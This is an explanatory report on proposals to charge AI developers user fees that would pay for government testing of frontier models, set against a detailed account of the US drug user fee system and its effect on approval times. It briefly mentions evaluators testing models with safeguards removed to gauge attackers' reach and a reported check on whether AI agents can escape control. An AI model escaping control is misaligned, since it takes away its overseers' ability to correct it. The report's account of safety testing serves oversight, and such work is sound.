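# User fees on AI developers to pay for government testing of frontier models

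## What is a developer user fee, and how does it differ from the alternatives?

A developer user fee is a compulsory payment that a government collects from AI developers and reserves for overseeing or testing their models. It differs from a contract between a developer and a tester of its choice, which is voluntary, and from an ordinary tax, which a legislature may spend on anything. Such fees are common outside AI. US drug companies, for instance, have paid for part of the review of their own products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA).

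In AI, the proposed fees would pay for government testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. The US government already tests such models, but it uses tax money and tests only when the developer agrees.

### What a government test involves

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the unit began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",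 according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By October, the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The testing agreements date from its time as CAISI, which remains the more familiar name.

A test begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often an unreleased one. Evaluators then give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. In a cyber test, they might have it attack a deliberately vulnerable network and record how far it gets. CAISI looks mainly for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons.

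Developers train their public products to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who met only refusals would learn little about what the model can do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators estimate what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals. The agreements also allow work in classified environments. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI can continue assessing a model after its release.

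The developer decides what to do with the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described developers testing a model, fixing problems and testing again to inform the decision to release it. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance. If she is right, a tester with a fixed budget will learn less about each new generation of products, which makes the question of funding more urgent.

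### Voluntary access in 2026

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not say how long or thorough each one was. The new agreements brought the number of participating developers to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their own agreements. Meta was not among them, although Tom's Hardware described the group as every major US frontier lab. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late June that the administration was pressing Meta, the last holdout among the large US developers.

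By then the White House had started setting up a second route. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

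The 30-day window was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The 30 days are also a maximum. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers need not wait the full 30 days, and the government cannot block a launch. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also contains no fee, and makes its implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", a stock clause in executive orders. An appropriation is money a legislature grants an agency from general taxes, so the agencies had to do the new work with whatever Congress gave them.

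The US finished the framework by the August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as cybersecurity assessments that the government invites developers to take. Kommersant's *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that developers of closed models agreed to give access 30 days before release and that models with open code are exempt. It also says experts will check whether AI agents can escape control, which goes beyond the hacking tests that US officials described.

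People outside the process have no official text with which to settle the discrepancy. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the metrics, the method of reporting results or any plan to publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

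On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

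The administration was also encouraging private checks. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which had signed with CAISI as xAI) signed a voluntary accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The United States entered December with publicly funded government tests and a promise of company-funded private audits, but no federal fee.

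### Three ways to pay

A government that wants frontier models tested can pay for it out of taxes, charge developers a compulsory fee, or leave developers to hire testers themselves. In practice, these options differ in who sets the amount, who chooses the tester, and who can stop the payment.

CAISI, for example, is funded by taxes. Congress sets its budget, currently $10 million a year, and can cut or end it. The Commerce Department runs the centre and appoints its leaders, so government chooses the tester. Developers have no say in these decisions through the budget, but they can still prevent a test, because the testing agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't examine a model unless a company supplies it.

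Compulsory fees come in two main forms. A transactional fee pays for one service, such as the review of one application or the test of one model. An assessment is a periodic charge that divides a regulator's costs among the firms it oversees, whether or not they used a service that year. Transactional income rises and falls with the number of models developers submit, while an assessment can cover staff, secure computers and research into better tests even in a year with few submissions.

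The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills a reactor operator by the hour for work on that operator's licences and inspections, and spreads much of its remaining cost across licence holders as an annual fee. Congress approves the commission's budget and requires it to recover most of that budget from the industry. The commission sets a fee schedule each year to meet that requirement, after public comment. Its own staff do the reviews. An operator that dislikes a finding cannot withhold its fees in response, because the commission may suspend or revoke the licence of a firm that does not pay.

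The United States has no comparable licence for frontier models, which limits what a fee could do on its own. If testing stayed voluntary, a developer could avoid a transactional fee by declining the test. An assessment on every large developer would remove that way of avoiding payment, but it still would not oblige anyone to hand over a model. A legislature would have to grant both the power to charge and the power to test.

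US law also restricts fees that agencies introduce on their own. A general 1952 statute lets federal agencies charge for a service that gives a particular recipient something of value, but the money normally goes to the Treasury unless Congress has said that the agency may keep it. A transactional fee for a requested test might fit this authority, but an assessment to support general oversight of the industry, with the proceeds reserved for the tester, would need its own legislation. New York's frontier-AI law already includes a fee on large developers.

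Under direct payment, a developer chooses, hires and pays its own outside evaluator. The audits promised under the September accord would work this way unless the signatories agree otherwise. Each company would set the price by contract with its auditor and could end the arrangement. The Associated Press noted that the large developers can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

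Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in mid-September, shows that the choice of tester can matter. NPR described it as the field's first embedded third-party evaluation partnership, in which Accenture's evaluators have employee-like access. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR did not report who pays for the evaluators, but even if they worked for free, Accenture would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

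An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their models. The government decides which bodies qualify, but the developer may choose among them and pay for the assessment, so the term "IVO" doesn't specify who pays.

### Money and other routes to influence

Economists and political scientists call it capture when a regulator's decisions drift towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Capture can happen without corruption, because honest officials can come to share an industry's view of what is reasonable. The cause may or may not be money.

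If an agency's salaries depend on payments from a few companies, its managers have a reason to keep those companies content, especially when the companies help negotiate the next round of payments. The pressure is stronger when a developer pays its evaluator directly, because a dissatisfied developer can hire another evaluator next time.

A developer can influence a tester through access, even without paying it. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free use of companies' computing power. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. A tester that needs a developer's model, documentation and engineers has a reason to avoid offending the developer, whoever pays its staff.

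Even without financial pressure, a developer that controls the release date can narrow an evaluation by leaving little time for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end received four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days of notice.

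Staffing also ties the government tester to the companies, because much of the expertise in frontier models is inside the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the post of CAISI director after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributed this to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the job. His removal gives little indication of whether he would have favoured his old employer, but it shows that a government tester faces pressure from its political superiors. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that closer White House control could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. A fee would directly affect the tester's budget, but it would affect the other ties only if the same law also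 covered access, time and appointments.

### The arguments for and against a fee

Supporters of fees argue that developers should pay for testing because they create the risk that makes it necessary and profit from the products. If taxpayers fund the tests, the public bears part of the cost of bringing a private product to market. Tech Times suggests that developers could also benefit, since cooperating with federal testing could win them credibility with customers such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors. Supporters see a fee as similar to an inspection charge, a normal cost of selling something that could do serious harm.

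Their other main argument is that fees would help testing capacity keep up with the industry. A transactional fee brings in money to test each additional model, and an assessment tied to developers' revenue or computing power would grow with the industry, whereas an appropriation changes only when Congress acts. OpenAI, which might have to pay such a fee, has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, according to the Associated Press. In August it also urged the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of cyber testing, but neither request was an offer to pay a fee.

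Opponents respond that the testing agency would come to depend on the companies it tests. The frontier industry is small, which makes this worry more concrete than in a sector with thousands of firms. If the five developers with CAISI agreements paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the fee income, and losing one would leave the agency short of money for salaries. Companies paying that much would also expect a say in how the agency spends it, probably starting with the speed of testing.

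The same concern motivates Mingyan Liu's proposal in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. She would add assessors from federally funded research centres, arguing that they have no stake in the result because they do not rely on developers' money. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment takes time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

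User fees raise objections besides regulatory capture. Protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons benefits everyone, which is the usual reason to fund something through taxes. A flat fee is a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google. Congress might also respond to fee income by cutting its own contribution, leaving the tester with no more money than before.

Supporters can reply to the charge of dependence that direct payment is risky because developers can choose a friendlier tester or withhold the money after a bad result, and a compulsory fee lets them do neither. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether regulators favour anyone who funds them or only funders who can bargain over the terms.

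## How does the US drug user fee system work?

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay a fee for each new drug application and an annual fee on drugs already on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States, collects both fees and spends most of the money on staff. Congress renews the system every five years, after the FDA and the drug industry negotiate how much companies will pay and how quickly the agency will work.

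### Why Congress introduced the fees

Before 1992, FDA could hire only as many drug reviewers as its appropriation would support, and applications waited in a queue. The average review took 2.5 years before PDUFA, according to a LinkedIn post by investor David Beier that appears in BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*. That is one person's figure and not a measured series, but Congress did set out to address complaints about slow review. Delays cost companies money because their patents kept running while FDA examined their applications.

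*Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* (Gaffney, 2025) describes the arrangement as a quid pro quo. Companies wanted faster reviews, but FDA needed more reviewers to speed them up, and Congress had not supplied the money to hire them, so companies agreed to pay for the extra staff.

But they feared that Congress would cut FDA's tax money once the fees came in. Industry had opposed earlier fee proposals partly for this reason. PDUFA therefore required the fees to add to appropriations, not replace them. To enforce this, the law sets three conditions, known as triggers, that FDA must meet each year before it can collect and spend the fees.

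### How FDA sets the fees each year

FDA does not choose how much to raise. Congress wrote a starting amount and a formula into the law, and the agency updates the total every summer for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the calculation for the year to 30 September 2026:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base carried forward from the previous year | $1,434,377,467 |
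| Inflation | $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | $4,000,000 |
| Change in expected workload | $0 |
| New posts promised in the 2022 renewal | $4,864,860 |
| Top-up of the operating reserve | $0 |
| Other costs of the 2022 promises | $40,627,674 |
| Target, rounded | $1,556,038,000 |

The inflation figure is a weighted average of two rates. FDA's cost per employee had risen by about 5.4% a year, and that rate applies to payroll, which made up 63% of the cost of drug review. Consumer prices in the Washington area had risen by about 4.3% a year, and that rate applies to the other 37%. The result is an increase of 5.03%.

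To adjust for workload, FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and safety documents it will receive and how many staff it will need to handle them. Managers then consider whether the agency could make use of more money that year. For 2026 they decided it could manage without an increase. Hiring had already proved difficult. In fiscal year 2025 the workload adjustment was meant to pay for four more reviewers at FDA's main drug centre, but the centre had hired only one by the end of the year.

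The reserve protects the agency if fees fall short or Congress is late in passing a budget. FDA must hold enough to cover at least 10 weeks of operating costs and must lower its fees if it holds enough for more than 14. It expected to start fiscal year 2026 with enough for 10.28 weeks, so it made no adjustment.

FDA then splits the target as the law requires, with 20% to come from application fees and 80% from annual program fees. To set the application fee, FDA divided $311.2 million by 66.469, the average number of full-fee applications over the previous ten years. This gave $4,682,003 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that does not. To set the program fee, it divided $1.245 billion by the 2,815 products for which it expected to collect the fee, which gave $442,213 per product.

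A ten-year average is necessary because the number of paying applications varies widely. It was about 82 in 2015 and 45 in 2022. In fiscal year 2024, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, application fees brought in 25% less than planned, but program fees brought in 6% more, and total income was almost exactly on target. An agency funded only by application fees would have fallen a quarter short of its budget that year.

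The rates fell for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, $2,300,376 for one without, and $416,857 for the program fee. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the decreases at 1.7% for applications and 5.7% for the program fee, although the base revenue rose by almost 6%. FDA sets each rate by dividing a total by the number of payers it expects, so a rate can fall while the base grows if FDA expects more payers or adds less to the base.

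### Who pays, and who does not

A company owes the application fee on the day it submits an application. Companies also owe a program fee for each approved prescription product. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to a limit of five program fees per application. The program fee stops applying to a product once FDA's list of approved drugs includes an equivalent version from another company. The fee therefore falls mainly on companies whose drugs have no generic competitors, which are usually the more profitable companies.

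*Authority to assess and use drug fees*, the section of the U.S. Code that governs PDUFA charges, requires FDA to waive a small business's first application fee. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. It pays the normal fees on later applications. FDA can also waive or reduce fees to protect public health, or when a company's limited resources would make a fee a significant barrier to innovation. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee unless the company also seeks approval for a more common condition.

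These exceptions cover a large share of the applications FDA reviews. In fiscal year 2025, companies paid fees for 68 applications and paid nothing for about 51, counting each half-fee application as half paid and half free. Rare-disease drugs accounted for 39 of the 51 and small businesses for 10. In 2022, more applications were free than paid. Because FDA sets its rates to reach a fixed total, the companies that pay cover the cost of reviewing the free applications.

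### What the money can pay for

FDA stresses that PDUFA payments are "not a fee for service". The money goes into a pool, so no company directly funds the reviewers of its own drug. FDA may spend the pool only on what the law calls the process for the review of human drug applications. This covers advice to companies during development, review of the application, related inspections, and supporting guidance and research. Staff record the time they spend on each activity, and FDA uses fee money only for time spent on permitted activities.

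The FDA has to pay for its other work in other ways. Generic drugs have a separate fee program. PDUFA money cannot fund most inspections unrelated to an application, or the review of advertising once a drug is on sale.

For the first ten years, FDA also could not spend fees on monitoring drug safety after approval. Rare side effects often become visible only once many more people take a drug than in trials, but FDA had to look for them with tax money while fees expanded the staff who worked on approvals. According to the legal history at CustomsMobile, the 2002 renewal added a sixth permitted use of fees, which was monitoring newly approved drugs for up to three years after approval. Congress removed the time limit in 2007. FDA can now spend fees on collecting and analysing reports of side effects, enforcing requirements for further studies, and running Sentinel, its system for detecting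 safety problems in health data. Sentinel received $10 million of fee money in fiscal year 2025. The dispute over how fees affect safety includes whether the original restriction harmed patients.

### The triggers

FDA must meet all three conditions every year. Under the first, its appropriation for salaries and expenses across the whole agency must be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. If it is smaller, FDA must refund the year's fees. In fiscal year 2025, the minimum was $1.59 billion and the appropriation was $3.52 billion.

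The second condition is that Congress must include the fee income in that year's appropriation act before FDA can spend it. Before 2010, FDA sometimes collected more than the act specified, and it still holds $78.9 million that it has no clear authority to use.

The third condition is that FDA must spend at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. The 1997 amount was $148 million, or $287.6 million in 2025 after adjustment. FDA spent $399 million in 2025, about 39% more than required. It can fall short by up to 3% without penalty. If the shortfall is between 3% and 5%, FDA can still use the fees but must charge less in a later year. If the shortfall is larger, FDA cannot spend any fee money on drug review.

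The floor on tax funding rises with prices but not with the number of drugs FDA reviews. It therefore stops Congress from withdrawing the tax money but doesn't stop fees from covering a growing share of the cost. FDA spent $292 million of PDUFA fees in the first five-year period and $1.36 billion in fiscal year 2025 alone.

Fees now pay for most of FDA's review of human drug applications. They covered 77% of the $1.76 billion FDA spent on it in fiscal year 2025, and the share has stayed between 74% and 78% since 2021. People also cite a lower figure, which is the share of FDA's whole budget, including its regulation of food, tobacco, medical devices and much else. Gaffney put user fees of all kinds at $3.3 billion of the agency's $6.9 billion budget in 2025, a little less than half.

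### The 2025 staff cuts

On 1 April 2025, FDA began laying off about 3,500 people. The cuts spared drug reviewers but removed policy and administrative staff who supported them. Two days later, Gaffney warned that the agency could fall below the triggers and have to return its fees, which would probably halt all reviews of medical products.

The danger came mainly from the third condition. Even if Congress leaves FDA's appropriation unchanged, the agency's spending on drug review falls if it dismisses tax-funded staff who do that work. PDUFA had a wide margin, but other programs with similar triggers were closer to the limit. In fiscal year 2024, FDA's spending of tax money was about 16% above the floor for medical devices and 17% above it for generic drugs. Former officials quoted in Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025) worried most about biosimilars, the lower-cost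 competitors to biological drugs. That program cleared its floor by about $10 million in 2024 but had come very close to missing it in each of the four years before. One former official said FDA was also cutting outside contractors, whose costs count towards the trigger.

The drug program avoided the collapse. FDA met all three PDUFA conditions in fiscal year 2025, and its tax-funded spending on drug review rose slightly. Staff time on the program grew from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time equivalents, although it fell a little at the main drug centre. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that industry representatives asked at a February 2026 negotiating session why payroll spending had gone up in a year of layoffs.

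This was only a partial test, because the layoffs came midway through the fiscal year. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that FDA employees were also concerned about the House of Representatives' budget proposal for 2026. The proposal would have satisfied the condition on total appropriations, but employees feared that FDA could meet the condition on review spending only by cutting other work. Companies wanted this rule as protection against Congress, but it can put pressure on the parts of the agency that fees don't fund. Gaffney suggested a grace period that would give FDA time to recover from a shortfall before it lost the fees.

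### The goals letter

The fee law sets what companies pay. In return, FDA makes commitments to the industry in a document known as the goals letter or commitment letter, which covers five years and contains dozens of targets for reviews, meetings and replies to companies' questions.

FDA negotiates the letter with the companies' trade associations. At a January 2026 session, staff from FDA's drug and biologics centres met the trade groups PhRMA and BIO, whose delegates included employees of Johnson & Johnson and Amgen, according to FDA's minutes (2026). The two sides also discuss the money, and in one finance session FDA suggested writing an exact figure for the 2028 base revenue into the law.

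Patients and consumer groups have a much smaller part. FDA opened the current round with a public meeting in July 2025, and it consults patient and consumer advocates separately during the negotiations. FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a log of the current round, lists 57 meetings with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three consultations with other groups over roughly the same period. These groups receive information and can comment, but they do not take part in the negotiations. When FDA (2026) presented the proposed agreement to consumer groups in April, they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. By 20 May, FDA (2026) had confirmed to them that the negotiations were over. The public can comment on the draft before it goes to Congress, but only after FDA and the companies have agreed on it.

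The best-known commitments are the deadlines for reviewing new drugs, which FDA aims to meet for 90% of applications. The deadline is 10 months for a standard review and six months for a priority review, which is for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the review period starts when FDA accepts the application, 60 days after submission.

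The deadline commits FDA to a decision, which can be a refusal. If the evidence is inadequate, the agency can meet the deadline by sending a complete response letter, which lists the problems and usually what the company could do about them. If FDA misses the date, the company has no right to an approval or a refund, though FDA reports its performance to Congress every year and the industry can raise missed targets in the next negotiation. Critics argue that a deadline can still influence the decision, since refusing a drug and defending the refusal may take more work than approving it.

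### One application, from payment to decision

A company with 2,000 employees that submitted a new drug application with clinical data on 1 December 2025 would have owed FDA a fee of $4,682,003. It would have filled in a cover sheet online, received a payment number, and paid by electronic transfer. If the company had not paid, FDA would have treated the application as incomplete and not accepted it.

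FDA had 60 days, until 30 January 2026, to decide whether the application was complete enough to review. If it had refused, it would have returned 75% of the fee, or about $3.5 million, and the company would have owed a full new fee to reapply. The review period started once FDA accepted the application, with a target decision date of 30 July 2026 with priority review and 30 November 2026 without it.

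If FDA had found the evidence insufficient on that date, it would have issued a complete response letter and kept the money. The company could then correct the problems and resubmit the drug without paying a second application fee. FDA would pay for the extra work from its pooled funds.

Annual program fees apply to products approved by 1 October, so a company whose drug was approved on 30 July 2026 and sold in three strengths would owe $1,250,571 on 1 October 2026. Approval on 30 November would delay the first program fees until October 2027. A company with 200 employees and no drug on the market would pay nothing for the application, but it would owe the same program fees after approval unless it qualified for another waiver.

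### Expiry and renewal

FDA's power to collect the fees ends on 30 September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law. Congress has renewed PDUFA every five years since 1997. Each expiry date gives legislators a chance to change the system, but also puts pressure on them to renew it, because a lapse would take away most of the money for drug review. FDA ended fiscal year 2025 with enough usable fee money to last about 11.5 weeks.

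The staff cuts made the latest renewal harder. Gaffney estimated, from interviews with current and former officials, that about half of the FDA's negotiating team had left. Negotiations with the industry ran from November 2025 to May 2026. He had expected them to start a month or two earlier and finish by February. He did not foresee every cause of delay, and the cuts may not explain all of it.

FDA published the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026. It planned a public meeting for 16 September and took comments until 16 October. The proposals keep the basic bargain. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to let a company deal with problems that inspectors had found at a factory. An outside assessor would study why some applications fail in their first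 review or miss their deadlines.

Changing the fees themselves requires legislation. FDA wants to halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early-stage US trial, and to limit the small-business waiver to US companies. It would also charge half a fee when the maker of an exempt rare-disease drug first seeks approval for a more common use. The first two proposals would make the fees a tool of industrial policy as well as a way to pay for reviews.

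Under the usual timetable, FDA sends the final agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027. Congress decides the final wording, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. Legislators often attach other FDA reforms to the bill, because few of them want to be responsible for letting the fees expire.

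## Did drug user fees make review faster?

The FDA approved new drugs much faster after Congress introduced user fees. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees paid for many of the extra reviewers, but approval times had started to fall several years before the fees began, so the fees probably explain only part of the improvement.

The answer also depends on which period is measured. Time to first decision ends when FDA first rules on an application, even if it only asks for more evidence, and FDA's deadlines apply to this period. Approval time runs from the first submission until FDA approves the drug, including any later rounds of review and the months a company spends answering FDA's objections. Patients and companies care mostly about approval time, because a drug can't go on sale until FDA approves it.

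### Approval times from 1987 to 2001

The medians below, in months, come from *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Each year covers the drugs FDA approved in that calendar year. Biologics are medicines made from living material, such as vaccines and antibodies.

| Year of approval | Standard drugs | Priority drugs | Biologics |
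|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 | 15 |
| 1994 | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| 1996 | 17 | 7 | 17 |
| 1997 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 1998 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| 1999 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| 2000 | 13 | 6 | 24 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the first five years. Review times for priority drugs reached their new level by 1995 and those for standard drugs by about 1998, and neither changed much afterwards.

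Biologics did not follow the same pattern. Their median approval time was longer in 2001 than in 1993, although their makers paid the same kinds of fees and FDA had deadlines for them too. FDA approved few biologics in any one year, so the median varied a lot from year to year. More reviewers also could do little about applications that weren't ready, and FDA officials told GAO that some companies had struggled to manufacture their products consistently or had submitted applications with serious safety questions.

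This series starts after the fees did, so it doesn't cover the years before them. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) is more useful for those years. It covers all 905 new drug applications that companies submitted from 1987 to 1994, including those FDA did not approve, which outsiders normally cannot see. The table gives approval times in months, first by the year a company submitted the application and then by the year FDA approved it.

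| Year | Median, by year of submission | Average, by year of submission | Average, by year of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| 1988 | 26.7 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| 1989 | 23.4 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| 1990 | 23.1 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| 1991 | 21.3 | 21.1 | 28.5 |
| 1992 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 32.6 |
| 1993 | not reported | not reported | 33.1 |
| 1994 | not reported | not reported | 25.5 |

The auditors left out submissions from 1993 and 1994 because their data ended in May 1995, when FDA had approved only the quickest of them.

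The columns differ because FDA had a backlog. If a company submitted a drug in 1987 and FDA approved it in 1992, its five-year wait counts towards 1987 in the first two columns and towards 1992 in the last. In 1992 and 1993 FDA approved unusually many old applications. About 24% of the drugs it approved in 1993 had waited more than four years, compared with 10% in 1994. GAO therefore preferred to group applications by year of submission, which keeps the backlog out of the figures for later years.

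The backlog makes 1993 a poor starting point for judging the fees. The 27-month median in the first table partly reflects old applications leaving the queue, so the fall to 14 months exaggerates how much the wait shortened for newly submitted drugs. Standard drugs submitted in 1992 and later approved took 20 months on average. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but 20 months is probably closer to what a company could expect when the fees began.

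### Why approval times were already falling

User fees explain almost none of the fall in median approval time from 29.1 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 23.1 months for those submitted in 1990. Half of the eventually successful 1990 applications had won approval by the end of 1992. FDA spent only $9 million of fee money in fiscal year 1993, and new reviewers need training before they can speed up review. The further fall to 18.7 months is harder to attribute, because FDA decided many of the 1991 and 1992 applications after the first fees had arrived.

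The AIDS epidemic is one possible cause of the decline in review times. Under pressure from patients and activists, FDA adopted rules in 1988 to speed up drugs for life-threatening illnesses, and in 1992 it began to approve some drugs on early signs of benefit. These reforms should mainly have sped up priority drugs, but standard drugs sped up more. The average for approved standard drugs fell from 35 months for 1987 submissions to 20 months for 1992 submissions, while the average for priority drugs fell from 23 to 16. The reforms may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation. The pressure may also have changed habits across the agency.

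Applications may also have improved. Successful applications from 1987 went through an average of 2.4 rounds of review, and those from 1992 went through 1.9. The average number of major amendments, in which a company sends FDA a large amount of new data or analysis, fell from 4.3 to 2.3. GAO described the process as getting "cleaner" but could not tell whether companies were submitting better applications or FDA was handling them differently. FDA did refuse to accept a larger share of applications for review, 27% of those from 1992 compared with 16% of those from 1987.

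The kinds of drugs under review do not seem to explain the decline. The auditors ran a regression on the 390 approved applications from 1987 to 1992, holding constant the drug's priority status, whether its active ingredient was new, the company's experience and the FDA division that reviewed it. Applications from 1992 still won approval about 11 months faster than those from 1987. Priority drugs won approval about 10 months faster than other drugs, and the most experienced companies won it about four months faster than inexperienced ones with no ties to other applicants.

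Extending the earlier trend doesn't reliably show how much of the later improvement came from the fees. From 1987 to 1992 the median fell by about two months a year. At that rate it would have reached 14 months for drugs submitted in 1994 or 1995 without fees, but it would also have reached zero by about 2001. The decline had to slow at some point, and the data don't show when it would have slowed without the fees.

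### Meeting a deadline without approving a drug

FDA's record can improve while companies wait longer, because a list of problems counts as a decision. Suppose FDA has 10 months for the first review of a standard drug and six months for a second review if the company has to resubmit.

| | One long review | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Month 16: approval | Month 10: list of problems |
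| Company resubmits | Not needed | Month 14 |
| Second decision | Not needed | Month 20: approval |
| Deadlines met | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Approval time | 16 months | 20 months |

In the one-review case, FDA misses its deadline by six months but settles the remaining questions with the company during the review. In the two-review case, FDA meets its deadline by stopping at month 10 and sending its questions in a letter, but patients get the drug four months later than in the first case.

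FDA approved 54% of standard drug and biologic applications in the first round of review in fiscal year 1998 but only 37% in 2001, according to GAO. The share that needed three rounds rose from 12% to 27%. If FDA finished its assessment late in the review period, it could meet the deadline by sending what it then called an approvable letter, which promised approval once the company had resolved certain issues. This started another round. Both FDA and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its goals.

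The delay was clearest for standard drugs with new active ingredients, whose median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2000 and 2001. A median can rise sharply when the share of successful drugs approved in one round falls below half, because the median drug has then gone through two reviews instead of one. For standard drugs as a whole, however, the median stayed at 13 or 14 months, so a second round was sometimes short. Some repeat rounds were unavoidable because FDA had asked for new trials or analyses that the application lacked.

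The FDA agreed to warn companies earlier about deficiencies that would prevent approval, and to use fee money to hire a consultant to study the review process. The problem has continued, and the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 includes another outside study.

Before the fees, approvals had also become faster without FDA becoming much more punctual. GAO applied the 1992 law's deadlines retroactively to applications from 1987 to 1993 and found that FDA would have met them for 67% of its decisions, a rate that barely changed over those years even as approval times fell by more than 40%. FDA objected that the comparison was unfair to its later work, because its letters could address one part of an application before the fees but had to list every deficiency afterwards. GAO accepted that this made year-to-year comparisons of punctuality unreliable.

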